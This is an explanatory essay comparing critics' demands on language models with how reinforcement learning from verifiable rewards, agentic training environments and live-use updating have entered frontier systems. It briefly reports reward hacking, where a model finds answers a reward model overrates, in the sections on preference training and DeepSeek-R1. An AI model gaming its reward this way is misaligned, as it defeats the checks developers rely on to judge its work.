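# Critics' ingredients in frontier language-model systems since 2024

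## What did the critics say was missing from language models?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Several well-known researchers have argued that this kind of prediction leaves out things intelligence needs, no matter how much data and computing power go into it. They include Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. Richard Sutton won the 2024 award for his work on reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward, and his former student David Silver led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks need explicit symbols alongside them. Between them, these critics have asked for learning from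 the consequences of actions, a learned model of the world, lasting memory, prediction in an abstract space, and training on video.

### A language-model system at the start of 2024

The typical system of early 2024 began as a transformer, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. In every layer, the list at each position is updated with information from earlier positions. The choice of information and the way it is used depend on the network's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Large models have billions of weights, and these hold everything a model retains from its training.

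Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, and at every position the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The error, or loss, is L = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 2.3 if p is 0.1 and 0.69 if p is 0.5. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

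Gradient training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. For each weight w, the training program calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step against the slope: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Every operation between the weights and the loss must be differentiable, meaning smooth enough to have a slope. LeCun's proposal relies heavily on differentiability.

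Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers trained it further on answers written by experts, and then on human preferences. The preference step uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions that scored well become more likely. In the usual version for language models, described in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. The reward therefore measures a rater's opinion of an answer rather than the result of acting on it.

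After that the developer froze the weights and released the model. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton complained that people expect expert ability from a system that talks and interacts all day while "the weights never change". Only a frozen model's context, the text of the current conversation, can still change. It affects each answer but is lost when the conversation ends. Silver and Sutton write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that typically little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next.

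Baseline language models could already call other software, although Silver and Sutton note that they had learned to do so largely from human examples. Researchers had also begun to train code-writing models on the results of running their code, and Silver and Sutton cite such work from 2022. Some of what followed therefore had precedents in language-model research, and its arrival after 2024 does not by itself show that anyone conceded to the critics.

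### LeCun's world model and planner

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) argues that an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because they already have a world model, an internal model of how the world works. They can foresee that taking a bend too fast will cause a skid without having to skid first. Machine-learning systems still drove less reliably than people after millions of trials in simulators, large amounts of data from human experts and hundreds of hand-written behaviours. LeCun describes common sense as a collection of world models, which an agent can use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible.

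He proposed an architecture of six modules, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had previewed a few months before. They are easiest to follow through one episode of planning:

1. The perception module turns signals from sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
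3. The world model predicts the state that each action would bring about: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module gives each predicted state a number C(s[t]), which measures the agent's "discomfort", and adds these up over the sequence.
5. The actor revises the actions to lower the total, going back through steps 2 to 4 as often as necessary, and then carries out only the first action or the first few.
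6. The short-term memory stores the states and their costs, and the whole process starts again from the new state.

The sixth module, the configurator, sets up the other five for each task. Engineers have used this kind of planning, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. LeCun's addition is that the agent learns the world model and part of the cost function from data. The other part of the cost function contains the agent's basic drives, such as avoiding damage or saving energy, and LeCun wants it fixed so that the agent cannot drift into bad behaviour. A trainable "critic" predicts the future values of this fixed part. Because this kind of planning is slow, the agent can also train a reactive policy, which acts without planning, to imitate the results.

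The agent plans with a learned model of the world because the world itself can't be differentiated. Without a model, the agent has to try several actions and compare the results to find how its reward depends on its action, which LeCun calls slow and potentially dangerous. A neural world model is differentiable, so the agent can calculate which change to its plan would lower the predicted cost without trying it in the world.

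LeCun made two objections to language models in 2022. The first was that they work on tokens. A list of probabilities over a finite vocabulary is a good way to express uncertainty about the next word, but nobody can write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video. The second was that they can do only very limited reasoning, because nothing in them searches for the best course of action towards a stated goal. By 2026, in the conversation with Manyika, he had added a complaint about cost. He said that developers patch a model's gaps with expert answers, but the supply of possible questions is infinite, and a model that looked brilliant fails on a new variant of a question. He also conceded that some systems now do a primitive kind of search, generating many candidate answers and having a second network pick the best, but he says these are no longer pure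 language models.

To solve the video problem, he proposes predicting an abstract representation of what comes next, which leaves out the details that no one could predict. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignores the position of every molecule. He calls his network design for this the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Video matters to him because, he argues, much of human common sense appears in no text. People get it from the physical world, and he thinks a machine could get a good part of it by watching.

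LeCun acknowledges gaps in his proposal. He does not specify how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into subgoals, and he calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design. He describes the workings of the short-term memory as "fuzzy". In 2022 he did not know whether anyone could build the hierarchical version of JEPA and train it on video.

### Silver and Sutton's agents that learn from experience

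Silver and Sutton argue that the best human text will soon be used up, and that imitating it cannot produce a theorem or technology nobody has thought of yet, because it contains only what people already know. They want agents to generate their own data by acting, so that the data improves as the agent does. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, most of them written by human mathematicians over many years, and then generated a hundred million more through trial and error, using software to check the proofs.

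The agents they describe have four features. The first is a continuous stream of experience, in which an agent carries information forward for months or years and pursues long-term goals, like a tutor who follows one pupil's Spanish from term to term. The second is a range of actions and observations richer than chat, such as running code, operating a computer through its screen, or steering a telescope or a robotic arm.

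The third feature is a grounded reward, one that arises from the environment. Silver and Sutton count human feedback as grounded when it measures a consequence. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward. An expert who reads the recipe and scores it is prejudging, and an agent trained on such scores cannot discover anything that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton also sketch how a user could stay in control. A neural network would choose which measured signals to reward, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, and the user's satisfaction would be used to correct that network.

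Last, the agents would plan and reason in terms of experience and not only in human terms. A model trained to reproduce human reasoning inherits its errors. Silver and Sutton suggest that a model trained 1,000 years ago might have reasoned about physics in theistic terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it. One way to provide that contact is a world model that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, including reward.

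Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), got from Sutton a more compact specification. An agent needs:

- a **policy**, which determines what to do in the present situation;
- a **value function**, which produces a number for how well things are going;
- a **state representation**, the agent's sense of where it now is;
- a **transition model**, which predicts what will follow if the agent does a given thing.

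The value function lets an agent learn to pursue distant goals. When a chess player takes a piece, the predicted chance of winning rises, and that rise rewards the move long before the game ends. The transition model learns from everything the agent senses, including reward, which Sutton considers a small but crucial part.

Patel objected that a system which predicts all of human writing must have built a model of the world along the way. Sutton answered that it predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel replied that one can ask a language model how a user is likely to respond, and it will give a forecast. Sutton agreed but denied that the forecast counts, because nothing in the model changes when the forecast turns out wrong. This criterion is demanding but useful, because an observer can check whether a system makes a prediction and then adjusts to the difference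 between the prediction and the outcome.

Sutton's texts seem inconsistent about whether a system must change its weights to learn. The 2025 essay defines an RL algorithm as one that adapts through trial and error "by any means", including both weight changes and adaptation within the context. A frozen model that corrects itself halfway through a task would seem to qualify. Yet Sutton told Patel that in a continual-learning system new information "just goes into the weights", and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, said on the Sequoia podcast that context can do part of the work but the weights must still be able to change. These later statements are stricter, and anyone judging whether today's systems have "memory" has to decide which standard to apply.

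### Marcus's symbols

Marcus says language models fall short in reasoning. LeCun cites *Rebooting AI*, a 2019 book by Marcus and Ernest Davis, for the claim that deep-learning systems need built-in machinery for manipulating symbols. A symbolic program applies explicit rules to its inputs, so a rule for adding two numbers works even for numbers the program has never processed, whereas a neural network has to learn the pattern from examples. Adding symbolic machinery would produce a hybrid that uses networks for perception and pattern-matching and symbols for exact reasoning. Marcus has since claimed that developments in language-model systems vindicate this approach.

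LeCun would rather do without symbols. In his architecture, reasoning is a search for actions that minimise a cost. When a choice is discrete, such as turning left or right at a fork, its actor can fall back on classical search methods. He leaves open whether this covers every kind of human reasoning.

### Who asks for what

The table compares the five ingredients with LeCun's proposals and with those of Silver and Sutton. Marcus's symbol manipulation is not one of the five, but it is relevant to them when a developer connects a model to a calculator, a code interpreter or a proof checker.

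| Ingredient | LeCun | Silver and Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the consequences of actions | Sparingly, because real trials are costly and dangerous | The centre of the proposal, with rewards measured in the environment |
| Learned world model | The centre of the proposal, trained largely by observation | Needed for planning, and learned from what follows the agent's own actions |
| Lasting memory | A store of past states and costs, not worked out in detail | A lifelong stream; in Sutton's later statements, weights that keep changing |
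| Prediction in an abstract space | Essential for anything as detailed as video | Abstractions that the agent finds for itself; no particular training objective |
| Training on video | The main route to common sense | Not a specific demand; the agent learns from its own senses |

The entries about abstraction on the Sutton side come mostly from his work after the essay. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave, describes a design whose parts all learn continually and that keeps creating abstractions of states and of periods of time.

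The first row includes a disagreement about the role of reward. Silver, Sutton and two colleagues published "Reward is enough" in 2021, and LeCun titled a section of his position paper "Reward is not enough". LeCun argues that a reward is a single number, so a system that learns from rewards alone needs an enormous number of trials to learn even simple tasks. A system that learns to predict what it observes gets far more information, and he expects most of its parameters to be learned that way, with reward playing "a relatively minor role". In 2025, Silver and Sutton still took seriously the idea that broad intelligence could arise from pursuing one reward signal well enough in a rich environment.

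LeCun and Sutton also disagree about how infants learn. LeCun reproduces a chart of the ages at which infants grasp that objects persist, need support and fall, and he reads it as knowledge gained mostly by observation, with very little intervention. Sutton sees infants waving their hands, moving their eyes and finding out what happens. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis. LeCun tells Manyika that eight-month-olds throw toys from a high chair to see them fall, and he calls this an experiment. Sutton agrees that a transition model learns mostly from sensation. Both want a predictor that goes from a state and an action to the next state, but LeCun would spend a research budget on learning by watching and Sutton on learning by acting.

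The critics also disagree about whether language models are worth building on, and Sutton's own statements differ on this. The 2025 essay says that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. A few months later, Sutton told Patel that a system without a goal is "starting in the wrong place", and that in practice researchers who begin with human knowledge get locked into it. Javed said on the Sequoia podcast that developers can pretrain as much as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. But he doubted that they could simply switch on continual learning in an existing model, because the new algorithms have to learn how to learn from the beginning.

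The critics named different missing ingredients, so each critic's claim has to be judged separately. A laboratory that devotes much of its computing power to reinforcement learning gets closer to what Silver and Sutton recommend, but does little that LeCun thinks important. Training on video is closer to LeCun's proposal, but Sutton's objection still applies if the finished model cannot learn from what it does.

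### How to tell whether an ingredient has arrived

Public argument tends to conflate two separate questions about each ingredient. One is how deeply the ingredient is built into language models. At the shallowest level, researchers have shown it in a small research model. At the next level, a developer has added it to a deployed model as a tool, a file of notes or an extra module, and the product would still work without it. At the deepest level, it is central to how the developer trains a deployed model, and without it the model would be a different one.

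The other question is whether the added ingredient meets the critic's own specification. Silver and Sutton require a reward to measure a consequence, which a passed software test plainly does. Sutton nonetheless treats mathematics separately, because a machine can compute what follows from a mathematical step but has to learn what follows in the empirical world. For a world model, LeCun requires a predictor that takes an action as input and a planner that uses the predictor to choose among actions. A model that only describes scenes well would not qualify. For abstract prediction, he requires the training error to compare representations, not words or pixels. He has rejected the idea of adding video to a language model's training data by cutting it into tokens, telling Manyika that "it doesn't work that well". Where a specification is incomplete, as with LeCun's configurator, we cannot judge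 whether a system meets it.

An ingredient can be deeply built into a system yet fall well short of the critic's specification, or the reverse. For example, developers might make reinforcement learning central to training but freeze the weights at release. Reinforcement learning would then be fully built in, but by Sutton's standard the system would meet only half the specification.

The evidence for answering either question is uneven. Developers that release their weights for anyone to download often publish their training methods too, while the closed laboratories mostly describe their products. Silver and Sutton's essay reflects this difference in its references. For reasoning models, it cites a full research paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released its model openly, but a web announcement and a product page for OpenAI's and Google's counterparts. For agents that operate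 a computer, it cites only announcements and product pages from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The critics are often guessing too. Javed named the code editor Cursor as a product whose models do keep updating from use, but he qualified his description of how this works with "as far as I understand". Sutton told Patel that language models make poor scientific subjects because outsiders cannot know what was in the training data, and so cannot tell whether a right answer shows generalisation.

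The critics are no longer disinterested either. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, and The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" as he launched his own firm. Both may well be right, but each now has a rival product to build. Closed laboratories have the opposite incentive, to announce a capability and keep the method secret. If there is no public evidence that a closed model uses an ingredient, the developer may have left it out or may just not have mentioned it, so any depth an outsider assigns to the model is a minimum.

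## How did learning from environment feedback enter language-model training?

Since the start of 2024, developers have increasingly based the reward in reinforcement learning on a check of the result instead of people's opinions of the model's answers. A program compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the code the model wrote, and turns the outcome into a number. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the reward as r = V(x, y), where the checking program V takes a question x and an answer y and returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average of r over the training questions.

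### From opinions to checkable answers

In preference training, people cannot rate the millions of answers that a training run produces, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their ratings. Over a long run, the main model tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. An answer key or a compiler is harder to exploit and takes little compute to use. But it works only where a program can check the answer, so training with these checks became common first in mathematics and programming.

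The first prominent model trained this way was o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. It writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes the training as fine-tuning on reasoning traces combined with reinforcement learning. o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on PhD-level science questions and high-school competition mathematics, and Epoch notes that OpenAI achieved this without a lot more training compute. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), four months after the o1 preview.

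### Group-relative policy optimisation, step by step

DeepSeek trained its model with an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. One round of it goes as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program computes the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
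4. It gives each answer an advantage, A = (reward − mean) / standard deviation, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than its siblings.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the model gives eight answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. The two large positive advantages balance the six small negative ones. If seven of the eight had been correct, the one wrong answer would have had a large negative advantage and each correct answer a small positive one.

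Two limits keep step 5 from changing the model too much. For every token, the program computes the ratio of its new probability to its probability when the model generated the answer, and it stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A narrow range makes training stable but discards the training signal from many tokens. DeepSeek used a very wide range, with ε = 10, for the first RL stage of R1. The second limit is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 training steps.

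Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a question when all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Every token in an answer also shares one advantage, so rewarding a correct solution reinforces any pointless detour it contains. Proximal policy optimisation, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a separate network as a value function to estimate expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The best-known recipe for reasoning models therefore omits a value function, which Sutton lists among the four parts an agent needs.

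### What DeepSeek found

DeepSeek's cleanest experiment was R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

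On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several sampled answers to each question. The average human competitor scores well below both figures. The model's reasoning also grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Training did not reward these habits directly, but they may have come from pretraining, since people often reconsider their ideas in writing. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that trace such reflection to the base model. One jump in accuracy, at step 8,200, occurred because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

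R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, applied RL, had the resulting model generate many candidate answers, and kept the best. This produced about 800,000 samples for another round of fine-tuning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since extended to cover R1). A second RL stage brought back reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer exposure led to reward hacking. The preferences were partly synthetic, since an earlier DeepSeek model made the judgements behind the 66,000 helpfulness comparisons. R1's training thus combined checkable rewards with preference tuning.

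### From single answers to software environments

In R1-Zero's training, each episode is a single answer, so the model never has to deal with the results of its actions. The next step was agentic RL, in which the model acts over many turns, calling tools and reading the results before deciding what to do next. Agentic RL is harder to run. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system for it, lists three difficulties: episodes vary unpredictably in length, some environments respond much more slowly than others, and the growing record of the episode needs a long context window.

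A typical environment is a software project with a bug in it. In the coding experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), each episode starts in an isolated container with a particular version of a program's source code. The model explores the code through a command line and a file editor, for at most 300 turns and 3,600 seconds. When the 128,000-token context window is nearly full, the software compresses the earlier part of the record. In such environments, developers can use the project's own tests to decide the reward.

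Software suits this method because a faithful copy of a programmer's computer is much easier to build than a faithful simulation for a robot, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an account of training at the code-editor company Cursor. (Learned simulators, which may one day be used for training too, belong with world models.) Environments have still become a large expense. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, call them central to how frontier laboratories train their models and cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year.

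*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives the most detailed recent account of the practice. It describes two open-weight models and calls RL "the central training paradigm" for advancing large models towards self-improvement. The larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token. Before RL, Xiaomi trains both models on data that includes recorded agent sessions, so that they know enough to find some solutions by trial and error. Each RL step then uses 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, for a total of about 25,000 attempts and between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens. By comparison, each R1-Zero step used 512 answers and at most 34 million tokens. The tasks cover coding, general office-style workflows, visual work and cybersecurity. Xiaomi varies the surrounding agent software as well as the tasks, so that the model does not come to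 depend on one set of tools.

Scores rose throughout the run. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash from 48.7 to 65.7. The percentage gains are smaller than R1-Zero's, but these models started much higher, and the tasks take many steps.

Xiaomi's reward no longer depends only on whether a program passes its tests. Two programs can pass the same tests even if one is clumsy or took far longer to write, so an AI agent compares the attempts within a group and redistributes the advantages among them. This gives a finer signal and makes solutions shorter. It also means that part of the reward once again depends on an observer's judgement, although the observer is now a machine that can inspect what the program does.

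### How much computing power goes to RL

At first, RL cost little compared with pretraining. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on the RL phase of R1, at a time when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining a model. After OpenAI released o3, the successor to o1, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis still judged RL spending to be generally small next to pretraining.

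Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the Pro model and $0.9 million for Flash. For Pro, 43.8% of the money went on generating attempts, 43.5% on updating the weights and 12.7% on grading. Pro's pretraining cost can be roughly estimated for comparison. Training on T tokens with P active parameters takes about 6PT arithmetic operations, an approximation that *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses. With 42 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that is 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips were Nvidia H800s rented at $2 an hour and ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed, the range that Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes for pretraining, then pretraining would have cost between $12 million and $28 million, and RL would have added something like 9% to 21%.

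RL's share is probably smaller when measured in operations instead of money, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training on it does. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at only 5% to 20% of peak speed during RL. Two reports of RL's share can therefore differ for the same run if one measures money and the other operations.

At least one developer claims to have scaled RL much further. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a coding model trained with 20 times as much RL as its predecessor on the same pretrained base, and said that post-training had used more compute than the base model's pretraining. The announcement doesn't give either amount of compute, and a small base model would make the claim easier to meet because it takes less compute to pretrain. Still, it shows that RL can use more compute than pretraining in a product that people use.

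The evidence for the biggest closed laboratories is indirect. SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training and larger RL runs. If that is right, RL has been central at OpenAI since 2024, but OpenAI does not describe its training in detail. The evidence from Xiaomi and Cursor is firmer, and it is enough to put environment feedback at the deepest level of absorption, because their models would be different models without this stage.

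It is less clear whether the spending can keep growing, because RL provides little information per unit of computing power. Pretraining learns from every token, while a task that ends in pass or fail gives at most one bit, however long it took. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that training on tasks hard enough to challenge a frontier model, which may take over a million tokens per attempt, gives less than one bit per million generated tokens. This puts figures on LeCun's old objection that a reward is only a single number. In reply to a related argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI says that there is little data on how RL scales and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. Xiaomi's grader is one effort to do so, since ranking 16 attempts gives more information than sorting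 them into passes and failures. Counting bits also ignores how useful each one is, and a bit about whether a long plan worked may be worth more than a bit about the next word.

### Does RL add ability or bring out what pretraining stored?

Silver and Sutton want agents to discover things that human data do not contain. If RL only makes a language model quicker to produce what it could already produce, it does not meet that goal, even if it raises benchmark scores.

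The dispute centers on a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k tries succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%. If it has that same chance on each of a hundred problems, it will solve about 5 of them with one try each and about 96 with 64 tries each. A second model that always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20 will score 80% however many tries it gets, so it leads on a single try but trails at 64.

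Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They compared publicly available models trained with verifiable rewards against their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better at small k, but their starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In a training run of their own, accuracy on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

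A model that answers a mathematics question hundreds of times may reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. The base model also overtook the RL-trained model in programming, where passing every test by luck is close to impossible. Yue and colleagues then measured how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's solutions, and found them typical of what the base model tends to write. They concluded that current RL mostly makes it easier to reach solutions the base model can already produce, and sometimes narrows the range of solutions the model can reach.

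By contrast, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k. A small model can therefore learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, though this result doesn't show where the teacher got them.

Researchers who disagree have focused on the length of the runs and the choice of problems. One of the coding models in the comparison had trained for 832 steps, against R1-Zero's 10,400. In 2025 Nvidia researchers replied with ProRL, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems on which its base model failed at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base.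 A curriculum moves the model from easier problems to harder ones, which could matter because, under the GRPO formula, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. After practice on easier problems, it may begin to solve a hard one occasionally and can then learn from it.

Other work suggests that the gains from RL depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted S-shaped learning curves to RL runs on very small models. Among models with 20 million parameters, performance under RL levelled off at a higher point for those that had seen more pretraining data. Rush reports a compatible result from a commercial model in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on code-heavy data before RL, and the lower the pretraining error, the better the RL went. These results suggest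 that developers cannot use RL to make up for a weak base model, though they do not mean that RL adds nothing.

The limits a developer sets during training also shape what the model can do later. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studied RL with a fixed cap on answer length. The trained models did better within the cap but gained less when later given more room to think. The effect may not be universal, since most of the runs used a single random seed. But it is a reason not to treat pass@k results as a fixed fact about RL, because Yue and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens when training their own models, and R1-Zero had improved markedly when DeepSeek raised its cap.

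For long tasks, the distinction between adding an ability and bringing out an existing one has less practical meaning. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes about one job in 27,000, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes more than one in three. On a strict reading of pass@k, the weaker model already had the ability, but nobody could have used it. Yue and colleagues say their result is about current methods, and suggest that larger runs and many-turn interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. Xiaomi's training has both. A decisive test would compare a frontier model before and after such training over thousands of tries, but only the developers of closed models can run it on those models.

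On current evidence, short RL runs on small models mainly sharpen abilities the models learned in pretraining. Longer runs seem able to add new abilities, but the clearest demonstrations are also in small models, and it is unknown how much these runs add in frontier models.

### What RL can take credit for

The strongest evidence for RL's effect comes from comparing a single model before and after RL. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with no change in pretraining, so the training in between made the difference. The same reasoning applies to Xiaomi's DeepSWE scores. These comparisons show that RL improves performance on the kinds of tasks it trains on, but not whether it sped up AI progress as a whole. People often use a trend line from Epoch AI to answer that second question.

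Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted two straight lines to the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025, and the best break between them was on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and about 15.5 points a year after it. When Epoch resampled the data, two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the criterion, so the speed-up is probably real. Epoch notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

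The dates count against the idea that reasoning models caused the break. Epoch's 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and o1-preview came out afterwards, on 12 September 2024. The best score had also begun to climb before then, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 127.3 in April 2024 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scoring 132.3 in May. Neither was a reasoning model. Developers may have been doing more RL before they marketed the result as "reasoning", but the index cannot show that. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures how long a task models can complete. Its time-horizon measure has a break in October 2024, which fits o1's release better.

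A later, broader analysis strengthens the link to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. On three of them (the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

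Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers used more RL, their models began to write out reasoning, and they spent more computing power on each answer. A chart of release dates therefore cannot isolate the effect of RL. In o1 the three changes were connected, since RL taught the model to make use of a longer chain of thought.

The fourth measure uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It shows no acceleration, as one would expect if the speed-up on the other three came mainly from training on particular kinds of task. But there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and where laboratories have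 concentrated their RL. So RL is a good explanation for faster progress in those fields and a weaker one for progress in general.

### How much of Silver and Sutton's specification this meets

Silver and Sutton's essay cites DeepSeek's work as an encouraging sign that the transition to learning from experience may already have started. Current practice comes closest to what they ask for in the actions models can take. A model that edits files, runs programs and reads error messages acts in an environment and observes the results, which is much richer than exchanging text with a user.

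Learning from environment feedback meets about half of what Silver and Sutton ask of rewards. A passed test is a grounded reward, but people choose the tasks, write most of the tests and decide what counts as success before the model begins. If the tests don't detect that a strategy is good, it gets no reward, just as when a human rater underrates it. Training environments like Xiaomi's are closer to a very large set of exams than to the user-guided rewards that Silver and Sutton outlined.

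This training is furthest from what Silver and Sutton describe when it comes to continuous experience. An episode of an hour or 300 turns is long for a chatbot but very short compared with the months or years they have in mind. Xiaomi uses contexts of up to a million tokens, which allow longer episodes, but each episode still ends and the environment resets. The next attempt keeps only what training has stored in the weights, and developers usually freeze the weights when training is over.

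Silver and Sutton's essay says human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for a machine's reasoning, and they expect a system that learns from experience to find better ones. DeepSeek, however, deliberately kept its model's reasoning close to ordinary language. R1-Zero had started to drift from ordinary prose by mixing languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. Its own tests showed that the reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it thought reasoning that readers could follow was worth the loss.

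### Learning from live use

Cursor has partly moved beyond freezing its models after training, as Khurram Javed had guessed on the Sequoia podcast. It began with Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. The reward depended on what users did with the suggestions, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

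In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described Cursor's use of the same approach for Composer, its coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights, tests the new version for any deterioration, and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. It keeps the cycle short because rewards collected from one version apply less well as the model changes.

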